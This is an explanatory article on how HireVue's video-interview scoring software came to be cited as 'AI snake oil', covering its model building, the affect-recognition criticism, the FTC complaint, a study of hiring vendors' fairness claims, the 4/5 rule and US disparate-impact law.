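# How HireVue became the standard example of "AI snake oil" in hiring

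## What did HireVue sell, and what does "AI snake oil" mean?

HireVue, a software company in Salt Lake City, Utah, sells employers tools for interviewing and testing job applicants. It began with recorded video interviews and in 2014 added software that scored them. From 2019 on, scholars, campaigners and journalists made the scoring software their usual example of "AI snake oil". Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, uses that term for products that firms sell as AI but that do not and cannot work as claimed. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in 2020 but kept selling hiring tools, and in June 2026 it announced a voice-based "AI Interviewer" (HireVue, 2026).

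### Two products

With HireVue's older product, recruiters write a list of questions and candidates record their answers on a phone or computer camera (Fortune, 2015). Someone at the employer watches the recordings later. Every candidate gets the same questions, and no software evaluates the candidates. HireVue stated that this product "does not perform any AI-driven analysis".

The scoring was an optional extra. HireVue's *Companies Make Digital Recruiting a Top Priority* (2014) promoted an early version, Insights, which the company said could predict future top performers from more than 15,000 attributes. By 2018 HireVue was selling the scoring as HireVue Assessments. The commercial reason was a problem with pre-employment assessments, the tests, games or scored interviews that employers had long used to decide which applicants go forward. Clients complained that candidates disliked them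 or quit at that step, as Loren Larsen, then HireVue's chief technology officer, recalled in *Reducing Bias and Widening the Candidate Pool* (2018). Hilton's old test had more than 100 questions and often took over an hour, according to the vendor's account in Best Practice AI's *Hilton Hotels and Resorts improves hire rates by 40%*. Using software to score the video interview would let candidates skip the separate test.

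Most customers never bought the scoring. Harwell's Washington Post report, *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019), became the main public source on the product. According to the report, more than 700 companies had used the video software for nearly 12 million interviews, and more than 100 employers, about one customer in seven, had used the scoring on more than a million applicants. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, put the share at about 20% in January 2021 and said it was rising (Kahn, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). So an applicant who "did a HireVue" had probably recorded answers for people to review, without algorithmic scoring.

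Outsiders and at least one client found the two products hard to tell apart. The Post's report originally named Goldman Sachs, along with Hilton and Unilever, as a user of the scoring. The Language Log post *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, published the same day, preserves the original wording. The Post later ran a correction explaining that Goldman Sachs had given it incorrect information and used only the video interviews.

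### How the 2019 scoring worked

HireVue built a separate model for each job at each customer. Parker told SHRM, the professional body for HR managers, that there were thousands of these models by 2021. Harwell's interviews with company staff and Larsen's 2018 blog post, *Train, Validate, Re-train*, together describe the steps in building one.

HireVue's psychologists first studied the job and picked a measure of success that the employer already recorded. Larsen's examples were sales quotas, customer satisfaction scores, the time an agent spends on a call, and annual performance reviews. People already doing the job then took the interview, "the entire spectrum, from high to low achievers", Larsen told the Post. Software turned each recording into numbers describing the words, the sound of the voice and the movements of the face. A machine-learning algorithm then looked for the combination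 of those numbers that best matched the employees' past performance.

Some early critics missed this last step. Language Log concluded from a scan of the company's website that HireVue had never trained its system on job performance. Larsen had described such training on that website sixteen months earlier. His description is only the vendor's account and doesn't prove that the training worked, but the design was more serious than the blog post suggested.

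HireVue then checked the model for adverse impact. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) define this as a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages members of a race, sex or ethnic group. If 50 of 100 men pass a test and only 30 of 100 women do, the test has an adverse impact on women, whatever its designer intended. *Hirevue Assessments and Preventing Algorithmic Bias* (Larsen, 2018) gives the example of a company whose best technical support staff tend to speak slowly. If men speak slowly more often than women, a model that rewards slow speech will favour men. HireVue's remedy was to remove the speech-speed measure, retrain the model and test it again.

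A HireVue patent contains a second remedy. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, studied the company's public documents and described it. A learning algorithm ordinarily minimises one total error over everybody, which lets the largest group dominate. The patent instead has the algorithm minimise

E = E_A + E_B + E_C + … + P

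where E_A is the model's error on group A, E_B its error on group B and so on, each adjusted for the size of the group. P is a fixed penalty that applies when one group's pass rate falls too far below another's, and is otherwise zero. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues called the proposal abstract and found no validation reports for it. They also warned that adding many such terms weakens each one and can stop the algorithm from reaching a useful model.

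Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, told Harwell that a standard assessment lasted about 30 minutes and had half a dozen questions. It could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29% of a score, and words and voice made up the rest. The software produced a report card on qualities such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability" (coping with irritable customers or colleagues). It then sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers by their "likelihood of success".

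Mondragon's 29% is a maximum, and Harwell gave no average. Mondragon's half a million data points work out at nearly 280 for every second of video, and many are presumably almost identical to their neighbours. Taking more measurements from each video also doesn't give the algorithm more examples of good or bad work to learn from. An employer with 200 people in a job has 200 examples, however many measurements the software takes.

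HireVue always said that recruiters made the decision and that the score was "decision support". Recruiters could open the recordings of people in the bottom tier, but Hilton's head of recruitment told Harwell that they rarely looked beyond the applicants the system had ranked highly. According to HireVue's own case study of Unilever, the software filtered out up to 80% of the candidate pool, and most of those people were rejected on the score alone. Candidates were not told their scores, which Larsen called "not relevant" to them. In 2019 the company declined to open the system to an independent audit, though Larsen said it was exploring the idea.

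### What employers said they gained

Hilton's executives credited the automated interviews with cutting the average time to hire from six weeks to five days. Unilever, also according to Harwell's report, said it had saved 100,000 hours of interviewing time and about $1 million a year in recruiting costs, and that what its personnel chief called "diversity hires" had risen by about 16%.

HireVue was only one part of the hiring process behind Unilever's results. Business Insider's *Consumer goods giant Unilever has been hiring employees using brain games* described that process in North America between July 2016 and June 2017. Unilever stopped sending recruiters to elite campuses, advertised on Facebook and LinkedIn, and dropped the résumé. Applicants played twelve games made by another vendor, Pymetrics, and only those whose results fitted the job went on to a HireVue interview. Hiring time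 fell from four months to four weeks, and the new hires came from 2,600 universities, up from 840. Advertising to everyone on LinkedIn would widen the range of universities even without an algorithm.

These figures all concern speed, cost or the make-up of the workforce, and none shows that the people hired did the job better. To show that, an employer needs evidence of criterion validity, which is how well test scores correlate with a measured job outcome. Suppose a hotel chain scores 200 applicants for its call centre, hires them all, and compares the scores with each agent's bookings a year later. If the high scorers make more bookings, the test has some criterion validity. If the correlation is near zero, choosing applicants at random would work about as well and would not require a licence fee.

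### The case against human interviewers

HireVue's general defence was that human interviewers are worse. "Humans are biased – every one of us is," Larsen wrote. He argued that interviewers ask different people different questions, have only a vague idea of what success in the job means, and fall back on gut instinct. He told the Post that they reject people over their shoes or how "hot" they are, and he called the recruiter's mind the "ultimate black box". Parker told SHRM that nobody can interview 1,000 people the same way by hand, or judge the answers consistently, "but algorithms can". HireVue (2025) still points to human bias, citing a Yale study in which scientists of both sexes, trained to be objective, preferred to hire men and offered them $4,000 a year more.

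Much of this defence is fair, and critics who compare the software with an ideal interviewer are making the wrong comparison. But customers could ask every candidate the same questions in a plain recorded interview, without buying any scoring. Scoring adds consistency, but the scores can be consistently wrong. They can also still reflect human opinion through the performance measure, since an annual review is one manager's view of one employee. HireVue acknowledged that risk and said it audited the performance data for bias. It also said its method was "measurably more accurate" than human evaluators at predicting performance. Evidence for that claim would settle the matter, but neither Larsen's post nor the company's statement on fair hiring included a figure for it.

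Later versions relied more on human judgement. According to a HireVue help page, only language counts towards the score, and the company trained its models on ratings that trained analysts gave to several thousand answers. The models therefore learn to rate answers as the analysts would, but this doesn't show that those ratings identify good workers.

### What the label means

In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the slides for a 2019 talk, Narayanan wrote that much of what companies sell as AI "does not and cannot work". His opening example was a hiring product whose maker claimed it could assess personality and job suitability from body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, ignoring what the candidate said. He called it "an elaborate random number generator". He did not name the company, and the description is a poor fit for HireVue's 2019 product, which took half an hour and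 also scored candidates' words.

His wider argument did cover HireVue. He sorted uses of AI into three groups. Perception, such as turning speech into text, was making real progress. Automated judgement, such as spam filtering, was imperfect but improving. Predicting social outcomes, including job performance, was "fundamentally dubious". He and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on a later book, call this last group predictive AI, meaning software that uses machine learning to forecast a person's future so that someone can make a decision about them. One example is a program that estimates whether an applicant will meet a sales quota, so that the employer can decide whom to interview. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, used the narrower term predictive optimization for automated decisions about individuals that rest on such forecasts.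 The paper took HireVue as one of eight leading cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of AI snake oil has changed slightly over the years. Their book defines it as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", as quoted in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes applications that do not "(and perhaps cannot)" work. A test that picks good workers slightly better than chance does work, in a sense, but it does not work as advertised if the brochure promised superhuman precision. Whether HireVue's product was snake oil therefore depends partly on which standard a critic uses.

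### Three questions under one label

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, told Harwell that HireVue's scoring was "pseudoscience" and "a license to discriminate". These charges need different evidence, and the first raises two questions, one about faces and one about prediction.

Affect recognition software is supposed to infer emotion, personality or other inner states, usually from the face. HireVue claimed to measure "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", according to EPIC (2021), the privacy group that filed a federal complaint against it. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who had just led a review of more than 1,000 papers on faces and emotion, told Harwell that software had become good at detecting a scowl but was still poor at identifying what it meant. People scowl when they are angry, but also when they are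 concentrating, are confused or have gas. This is strong evidence against inferring temperament from a face, but weaker evidence against the cruder claim that people who smile more in an interview do better at a hotel desk. That could be true even if a smile revealed nothing about character, and SHRM quoted HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, saying that the company had found such correlations in some customer-facing roles.

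Removing facial analysis from the score doesn't settle whether anyone can predict job performance from an interview, because most of the score came from words and voice. The answer also depends on what counts as performance. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a decision-maker cares about from the proxy recorded in the data. For example, a call-centre manager may want helpful agents but have only a log of call times. A model could predict call times very well and still favour agents who hurry customers off the phone.

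A test's fairness is separate from its accuracy. A lottery would pass every group at about the same rate over many applicants, even though it predicts nothing about how well they would do the job. An audit that finds no bias therefore doesn't show whether a product's scores predict performance. An accurate test can still have an adverse impact, for instance if one group has had less chance to learn a skill the job requires. HireVue now tells customers that a legally defensible assessment must both predict performance and show little or no adverse impact.

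## How did HireVue become the critics' standard example?

In December 2018, the AI Now Institute published a long report on the dangers of AI that did not mention HireVue. A year later, it called for a ban on face-reading software in hiring and named HireVue as a problem case. Most of this change happened in about two months, and it began with a newspaper report.

### From physiognomy to "digital snake oil"

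*AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) compared affect recognition to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features. Physiognomy had made racism seem scientific in the nineteenth century, and the researchers feared that software was reviving the practice. The report listed hiring among the worrying uses of affect recognition, but its examples were a university in Minnesota that watched students' faces through a webcam and a company, Affectiva, that wanted to monitor drivers' emotions. Its one detailed hiring case was an experimental Amazon program that ranked job candidates and marked down résumés containing the word "woman". The report called for strict regulation of affect recognition, but not yet for a ban.

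HireVue became linked to the label "snake oil" on 22 October 2019, when the Washington Post published Harwell's report. In an early version, reprinted by the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, Harwell wrote that some AI researchers considered the system "digital snake oil", a blend of superficial measurements and arbitrary number-crunching. He quoted nobody using the phrase. Whittaker's word was "pseudoscience", and Barrett called herself "strongly skeptical". Luke Stark, a Microsoft researcher speaking for himself, doubted that intonation and turns of phrase reveal personality, and warned of the "charisma of numbers". Narayanan does not appear in the report. "Snake oil" was therefore Harwell's summary of the critics' views, and he applied it to HireVue some weeks before Narayanan gave his talk.

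The wording was still in a copy of *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019) printed in March 2020, after the Post had removed Goldman Sachs from the client list and added a paragraph about a legal complaint. That copy is on the Maryland legislature's website, which gives some idea of how widely the report circulated.

Bloggers repeated the accusation. Geek News Central's *HireVue Uses a Face Scanning Algorithm to Decide Who to Hire* (2019) copied the "digital snake oil" sentence almost word for word on the day it appeared. Language Log called the product "fake AI" and argued that secret, unverified algorithms probably predict nothing. One of its readers doubted that Hilton and Unilever would pay for something useless, and added that snake oil that reliably cures is no longer snake oil. Another replied that managers are good at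 deceiving themselves and like to follow each other. Neither reader had data on how the people hired had performed, which they would have needed to settle the question.

Ask The Headhunter, a job-search site, used the exact phrase "AI snake oil" in a post headlined "HireVue: Selling AI snake oil to gullible HR". It drew on the Post's report. The headline resembles a line in Narayanan's slides, where he wondered why HR departments were "apparently so gullible", though that could be a coincidence.

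### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 6 November 2019 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate HireVue. AI Now had recommended the year before that such agencies apply truth-in-advertising law to AI products. US law treats a claim as deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for it, and HireVue looked like an obvious target because it advertised a measure of "emotional intelligence".

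According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company was deceptive when it denied using facial recognition. Most people take that term to mean identifying someone from their face, which EPIC did not accuse HireVue of doing. EPIC relied on a broader FTC definition that includes software that merely detects the geometry of a face or analyses its expression. HireVue's denial was false under that definition, but could well have been true in the everyday sense.

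EPIC also charged HireVue with unfair practices. The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities, that they could not opt out or challenge a score, and that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for its "secret, unproven algorithms". EPIC also argued that because the United States had endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the FTC should treat those principles as established public policy and hold HireVue to them.

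The question of whether the scores predicted anything came up mainly through the word "unproven". EPIC presented no test of the product, and a complaint is only a request for an investigation. EPIC also made the scoring look more widespread than it was. It wrote that HireVue assessed candidates for more than 700 employers, but that was the number using the video software, and only about one in seven of them had bought the scoring. EPIC also described the models as built on data from top performers, whereas Larsen had told the Post that HireVue used data from the whole range of employees. The difference matters because a model trained only on good workers cannot learn what separates them from bad ones. EPIC attributed its description to HireVue, so the discrepancy may come from loose marketing.

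HireVue was already in the news when EPIC filed its complaint, and the complaint kept it there. EPIC's list of press coverage includes pieces by the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Brookings Institution and Inside Higher Ed, all from the two weeks before the filing. The Washington Post covered the complaint itself in *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019).

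### The "elaborate random number generator"

Narayanan gave his talk at MIT later that November. The line people remember from it is that a hiring product was "essentially an elaborate random number generator". The slides don't support reading this as a verdict on HireVue, though it is easy to read it that way.

Narayanan was describing a product that scored 30-second videos. He did not name its maker, but it was probably 8 and Above, a much smaller vendor than HireVue. His slide cites a paper by Cornell researchers on hiring vendors, which reproduces a sample candidate profile that 8 and Above made from a 30-second video. HireVue appears only on the next slide, as one entry in the paper's table of vendors. Narayanan wrote in his notes that he was showing the table "not to name names" but to show how widespread the problem was, and that not every company in it used AI to assess candidates.

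He reported no test of the 30-second product either. "Common sense tells you this isn't possible," he wrote, adding that AI experts would agree. Appealing to common sense is a reasonable starting point for judging a prediction based on half a minute of body language, but it is a weaker argument against one based on half an hour of answers to questions about the job. The rest of his evidence concerned other kinds of prediction, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again.

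The mix-up is understandable because Narayanan wrote that "millions of people" had faced such systems, and readers who had read the Post a month earlier would have thought of HireVue.

People have similarly linked results about other products to HireVue. In the discussion under the Language Log post, a reader cited Amazon's abandoned recruiting program as a warning. Amazon had trained the program on ten years of its own hiring, mostly of men, so it learned whom the company used to pick. HireVue trained its models on how employees performed once hired. That can also introduce bias, but in a different way, and Amazon's failure doesn't show that HireVue's models failed.

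In a better-known case from 2021, reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested video-scoring software from Retorio, a Munich company. It gave the same woman different personality scores when she put on glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. HireVue's applicants had worried for years that such things might affect their scores, and the Press Herald text mentions advice to sit in front of a plain white wall in case clutter lowered them. Their worry was reasonable, but the experiment confirmed it only for Retorio's software.

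### AI Now's case for a ban

*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) made twelve recommendations in December 2019, the first of which was to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives. Reuters reported that the institute put the ban first because science did not justify the technology and there was still time to stop it from spreading (SABC News, *Researchers criticise AI software that predicts emotions*). The example of the technology this time was HireVue.

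The scientific part of the argument was already in the 2018 report. Applied to HireVue, it goes like this:

1. Affect recognition assumes that everyone has the same few basic emotions and shows them on the face in the same way. The psychologist Paul Ekman made this theory famous, and AI researchers built on it as though it were settled.
2. The theory is wrong. What a face does depends heavily on the situation and on culture.
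3. Software that reads emotion or character from facial movements will therefore often be mistaken.
4. Nobody should lose a job opportunity because of such a reading.
5. HireVue's software makes such readings.

Barrett's review is the main support for the second and third steps. It found that software was better at detecting facial movements than at interpreting them. Her team included a computer vision expert and examined the algorithms as well as the psychology.

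An invented example shows why even perfect detection of scowls wouldn't reliably identify anger. Suppose an applicant is angry in 10 of 100 video clips. The applicant scowls in 6 of those 10, and also in 14 of the other 90, out of concentration or confusion. Software that detects scowls perfectly would flag 20 clips as angry, but the applicant would be angry in only 6 of them, or 30%.

The first four steps of the argument are strong. The fifth is weaker because HireVue fitted its models to job performance, and such a model can give higher scores for smiling simply because good hotel clerks smile a lot, without inferring anything about emotion. The way to test such a model is to score the same people with and without the facial data and see which scores better match their later job performance.

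HireVue's own descriptions of its product made this defence harder to use. The company told the Post that its software used facial movements to gauge how excited applicants were about a task or how they would behave around angry customers. Its report cards rated "personal stability". These are claims about what a person is like inside, and Barrett's evidence applies fully to them. AI Now's argument seems to defeat much of what HireVue said its product measured, but not to establish that the final ranking was worthless.

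Barrett's point about context is also a problem for the ranking. A pattern found in employees' expressions helps only if it also holds for applicants, who have a reason to perform. Nicolette Vartuli, a student who told the Post about her interview for an investment-banking job, had researched HireVue beforehand and smiled "often and wide". Duke University's economics department published a guide to the interviews, and a Reddit user suggested gluing googly eyes to the webcam to make eye contact easier. HireVue insisted that nobody could trick the system. But if every applicant learns to smile for the camera, the system can't use smiles to distinguish good clerks from bad ones.

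Some applicants can't adapt at all. An autistic reader of Language Log said that people, including human interviewers, often mistake the reader's flat expression and tone for a lack of enthusiasm, but that meeting in person at least offers a chance to correct them. A model trained on a workforce with few autistic people would have few examples from which to learn that a flat expression can mean something else.

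### HireVue's answer, and the end of facial analysis

In 2019 HireVue's Larsen called the criticism uninformed and said that "most AI researchers have a limited understanding" of the psychology of workers. He said it was "not logical" to assume that the software eliminated people unfairly, since 999 of 1,000 applicants for one job will be rejected with or without AI. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't address the critics' question of whether the software rejected the right 999 applicants.

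HireVue had begun to drop visual analysis within months. On 12 January 2021 it announced that it had removed the feature from all new assessments early in 2020 (HireVue 2021), and the SHRM report dates the change to March 2020. HireVue said that software had become better at analysing language and that, according to its internal research, visual data "no longer significantly added value".

This concession is smaller than it seems. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". Two measurements that move together carry much the same information, so dropping one reduces accuracy only slightly, even if each would have predicted something alone. For the same reason, the 29% of a score that could come from the face didn't measure how much the face contributed to accuracy, since a model can spread weight over two overlapping signals when either would do. HireVue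 was saying that faces had become redundant, and it did not answer Barrett's objection that faces are a poor guide to what people feel.

EPIC (2021) noted that the announcement came a year after its complaint and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. Parker more or less agreed about the outcry, telling SHRM that the visual component had come to contribute so little that "it wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". HireVue made the change four months after the complaint, and both explanations are probably true, since a company can more easily give up a feature that adds little when it is also damaging the company's reputation. But if HireVue was protecting its reputation, it is odd that it waited ten months to tell the public.

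The announcement didn't end the criticism. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still using intonation and behaviour. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics and former HR manager, told SHRM that intonation and word choice had no credible causal link to success at work either. Zuloaga replied that pauses and tone were small factors, and that the company was reviewing them for bias. She also denied the popular idea that the product told you who people are from the way they talk, which she said "would be a horrible model if it were true". HireVue had itself encouraged that idea by talking about psychological traits.

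The European Union later turned something close to AI Now's first recommendation into law. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment as well. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban would cover judging an applicant's excitement from facial movements, as HireVue's software did in 2019. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that linked smiles directly to sales without inferring any emotion. The ban does not cover scoring a written transcript, because text is not biometric data. A HireVue assessment that scores only language can therefore remain on sale in Europe, though it must meet the Act's separate rules for high-risk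 hiring software.

### Why HireVue and not a smaller company

HireVue had competitors with similar products. The Post's report mentioned one, VCV, whose software analysed candidates' voices and answers in phone interviews, but hardly anyone has cited VCV since.

HireVue differed most obviously in size. It had famous clients and more than a million scored applicants, and in September 2019 it announced that the private-equity firm Carlyle would become its majority owner. Universities were coaching students for its interviews, so reporters could easily find people to talk about them. About a dozen, including some who had got the job, told the Post that the experience was alienating and dehumanizing. Two months before the Post's report, Illinois had already passed the first US law requiring employers to explain AI interview systems to applicants and get their consent. One of its sponsors, Jaime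 Andrade, said he acted after learning how many people were rejected at the AI stage of an interview.

HireVue also gave its critics plenty to quote. It claimed "superhuman precision", according to the Post, and its executives gave interviews full of striking numbers, but it didn't provide evidence that an outsider could check. A smaller vendor might have had a worse product, but few readers would have heard of it, and the Post couldn't have named customers like Hilton and Unilever near the top of its report.

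HireVue's use of facial analysis also helped make it the standard example. Most of a HireVue score came from words and voice, but being scored on your facial expressions is easier to picture, and to dislike, than being scored by a statistical model of your vocabulary. Facial analysis also let critics draw on the long and ugly history of judging people's character from their faces. Language Log illustrated its post with Charles Darwin's story of nearly losing his place on the *Beagle* because the captain, who believed in physiognomy, distrusted the shape of his nose.

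## What did the 2020 study of hiring vendors find about claims of fairness?

HireVue claimed that its software predicted performance and reduced bias. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), researchers based at Cornell, surveyed what vendors told the public about both. They asked how companies that sell algorithmic pre-employment assessments build them, validate them and check them for bias. The preprint appeared in June 2019, four months before the Washington Post's report, and the published version in January 2020. Narayanan's slides reproduced the paper's table of vendors.

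### Eighteen vendors and their websites

The researchers started with the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a database of companies, and added 22 from two reports on hiring technology. They dropped 39 that had no English-language website, then every company that didn't assess applicants at the screening stage, which left 45. They then excluded 22 that did not obviously use prediction or did not offer an explicit test, and 5 that published too little to classify, leaving 18 companies.

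In April 2019, the researchers searched the 18 vendors' websites, following every internal link, downloading white papers and watching webinars. They did not test any products or ask for demonstrations. They ignored news articles so that they could compare all the vendors on the same basis.

Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, sometimes only to point out that human recruiters are biased. Seven discussed legal compliance or the adverse impact of their own tests, and three of those named the 4/5 rule. Evidence that the tests worked was much scarcer. The researchers found no validation information at all for 13 vendors, and two of the other five merely claimed to have validated their tests. A few rows of the table give the flavour:

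| Vendor | Type of test | Built from | Validation information | On fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | games, questions, video | employer's data, or pre-built | none found | 4/5 rule |
| pymetrics | games | employer's data | small case study | 4/5 rule |
| Good&Co | questions | employer's data, or pre-built | multiple studies | adverse impact |
| 8 and Above | phone, video | tailored without employer's data | none found | bias mentioned |

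HireVue's website nevertheless promised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment", and the public had no evidence against which to check the words "highly valid". The blank in HireVue's row doesn't prove that the company had never validated anything. It may have shown studies to clients, and Larsen had described fitting the models to employees' job performance.

Some of what Raghavan and colleagues found favours HireVue. HireVue and pymetrics gave the most detailed accounts of how they removed bias, while others, such as Knockri, said only that they fixed it. The researchers stressed that their paper was not an exposé and that many vendors exist because they want something fairer than traditional hiring. They also said that they could not tell how well any of the tools worked without more openness from the vendors, so the paper does not prove that HireVue's product failed.

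### How the vendors removed bias

HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire all described some version of the same loop:

1. Fit a model that predicts the chosen measure of job performance.
2. Score people from different groups and compare their pass rates.
3. If one group passes much less often, find the inputs most closely tied to membership of that group, and remove them or give them less weight.
4. Refit the model, compare the pass rates again, and repeat until the gap is small enough.

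Larsen's example of slow-talking support staff illustrates the third step. The vendor needs to know each person's sex or race while building the model, but the finished model doesn't take either as an input.

That last feature matters legally. The simplest way to equalise pass rates is to rank women and men separately and pass the top half of each group. The US Employment Service once did something similar with its General Aptitude Test Battery, reporting scores as percentiles within ethnic groups. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986, and Congress banned it in 1991 because it treats two people with the same answers differently. The vendors' loop avoids this problem, but it can lose information that separate rankings would keep. If slow speech does identify good support staff among both men and women, deleting it makes the ranking worse within both groups.

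HireVue and pymetrics said that removing inputs could sharply reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. This is plausible for a model with thousands of overlapping inputs, because the remaining inputs can substitute for those removed. Another possible explanation is that the models had little accuracy to lose. Only published validity figures from before and after the change would show which explanation is right.

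### The 4/5 rule in numbers

The vendors' usual target in step four was the 4/5 rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 50% of men pass a test:

- If 42% of women pass, the ratio is 42 / 50 = 0.84, and the test satisfies the rule.
- If 36% of women pass, the ratio is 36 / 50 = 0.72, and it does not.

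Whether a test satisfies the four-fifths rule depends on the employer's cut-off score. If men's and women's scores in the first case follow bell curves of the same width, pass rates of 50% for men and 42% for women mean that the women's average is about a fifth of a standard deviation below the men's. If the employer keeps the same scores but passes only the top 20% of men, which is roughly how selective Unilever was at its strictest, about 14.8% of women pass. The ratio drops to 0.74, and the test no longer satisfies the rule. Raghavan and colleagues noted that the rule has no clear equivalent for software that ranks people, so a vendor may have to pick a cut-off and test there. A vendor's claim to satisfy the rule is incomplete unless it names the cut-off.

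A coin toss satisfies the rule on average while predicting nothing. If applicants pass when they get heads, each group's expected pass rate is 50%, and the ratio of the two rates is 1. With only ten men and ten women, six men and four women might get heads by chance, and the ratio of 0.67 would fail the rule. With thousands of applicants, a coin toss would almost never fail.

### Why a test that passes may never need to be valid

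The law gives vendors a reason to care more about pass rates than about prediction. In a disparate-impact case, someone challenges a neutral-looking practice because of its effect on a group. The plaintiff must first show that the practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, typically with a validity study. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that works as well with less impact.

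If a vendor evens out pass rates in advance, a plaintiff will have difficulty getting through the first stage, and the employer may never have to reach the second. The Uniform Guidelines, as reprinted in Corada's *General Principles*, "do not require a user to conduct validity studies" of procedures with no adverse impact, though they encourage the use of valid ones. Raghavan and colleagues concluded that validating such a test becomes more of a business decision than a legal duty. Clients may still insist on validation because they are paying to find good workers.

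Under the guidelines, an employer has to show that a test measures what the job requires only when pass rates differ between groups, so a useless test that rejects every group at the same rate can escape that requirement. This qualifies a point that defenders of the law often make. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

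The third stage gives vendors another reason to run the loop. Searching for a fairer test used to be slow and expensive, but software can compare many versions of a model at almost no cost. An employer that doesn't make the comparison might have trouble arguing that no better alternative existed. Raghavan and colleagues thought the availability of cheap de-biasing could create a legal obligation to use it, though they knew of no court that had yet considered the technique.

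They also wanted vendors to look for differential validity, which is when a test ranks members of one group more accurately than members of another. This can happen even when pass rates are equal. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each would do the job well. The test passes 50 of each, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1. Of those who pass, 35 of the men would do well but only 25 of the women, which is no better than picking women at random.

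| | Good workers who pass | Good workers the test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 35 | 15 |
| Women | 25 | 25 |

A capable woman is much more likely to lose out than a capable man, and the pass rates would not reveal it. To find the problem, a vendor has to track how people in each group performed. Most of the websites lacked this kind of evidence, and vendors had little incentive to collect it because the law emphasises pass rates.

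### The rule is losing its federal backing

The legal pressure that shaped these products has since weakened. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested solely on disparate impact by the end of that month, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers would get letters allowing them to sue on their own. One of them, a former Amazon driver, sued the EEOC instead, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). She had argued that delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks and harmed women most.

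The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional, though still in effect. They argued that employers should be able to presume that tests are job-related, and should be liable only for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. They complained that the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion validity study alone. They also argued that an employer can't know whether it is exempt from validation until it has counted its applicants by race, so the exemption pushes employers to think about race.

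The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned in its opinion that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Deleting an input from a hiring model because it lowers one race's pass rate closely resembles such a step. Vendors could therefore face legal risk for running the de-biasing loop, which in 2019 had seemed legally safer than skipping it.

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that by July the EEOC planned to issue its final withdrawal of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Agenda dates often slip. The EEOC then sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The Labor Department has already rescinded its own copy of the guidelines (listed in Duane Morris' *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative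 Action Requirements*).

None of this repeals disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. National Law Review pointed out that withdrawal would remove employers' standard method of proving that a test is job-related while leaving them open to the same lawsuits. Courts may also keep using the old principles. A vendor's claim to satisfy the 4/5 rule still matters in a private lawsuit, even though the federal agencies that wrote the rule are abandoning it.

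### HireVue's audit

HireVue eventually hired an outside firm to examine its fairness claims. The firm was ORCAA, run by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and well-known critic of harmful algorithms. HireVue announced the results in January 2021, along with the end of visual analysis. ORCAA examined one common use of the product, the pre-built assessments for early-career applicants. According to HireVue, ORCAA found that these worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

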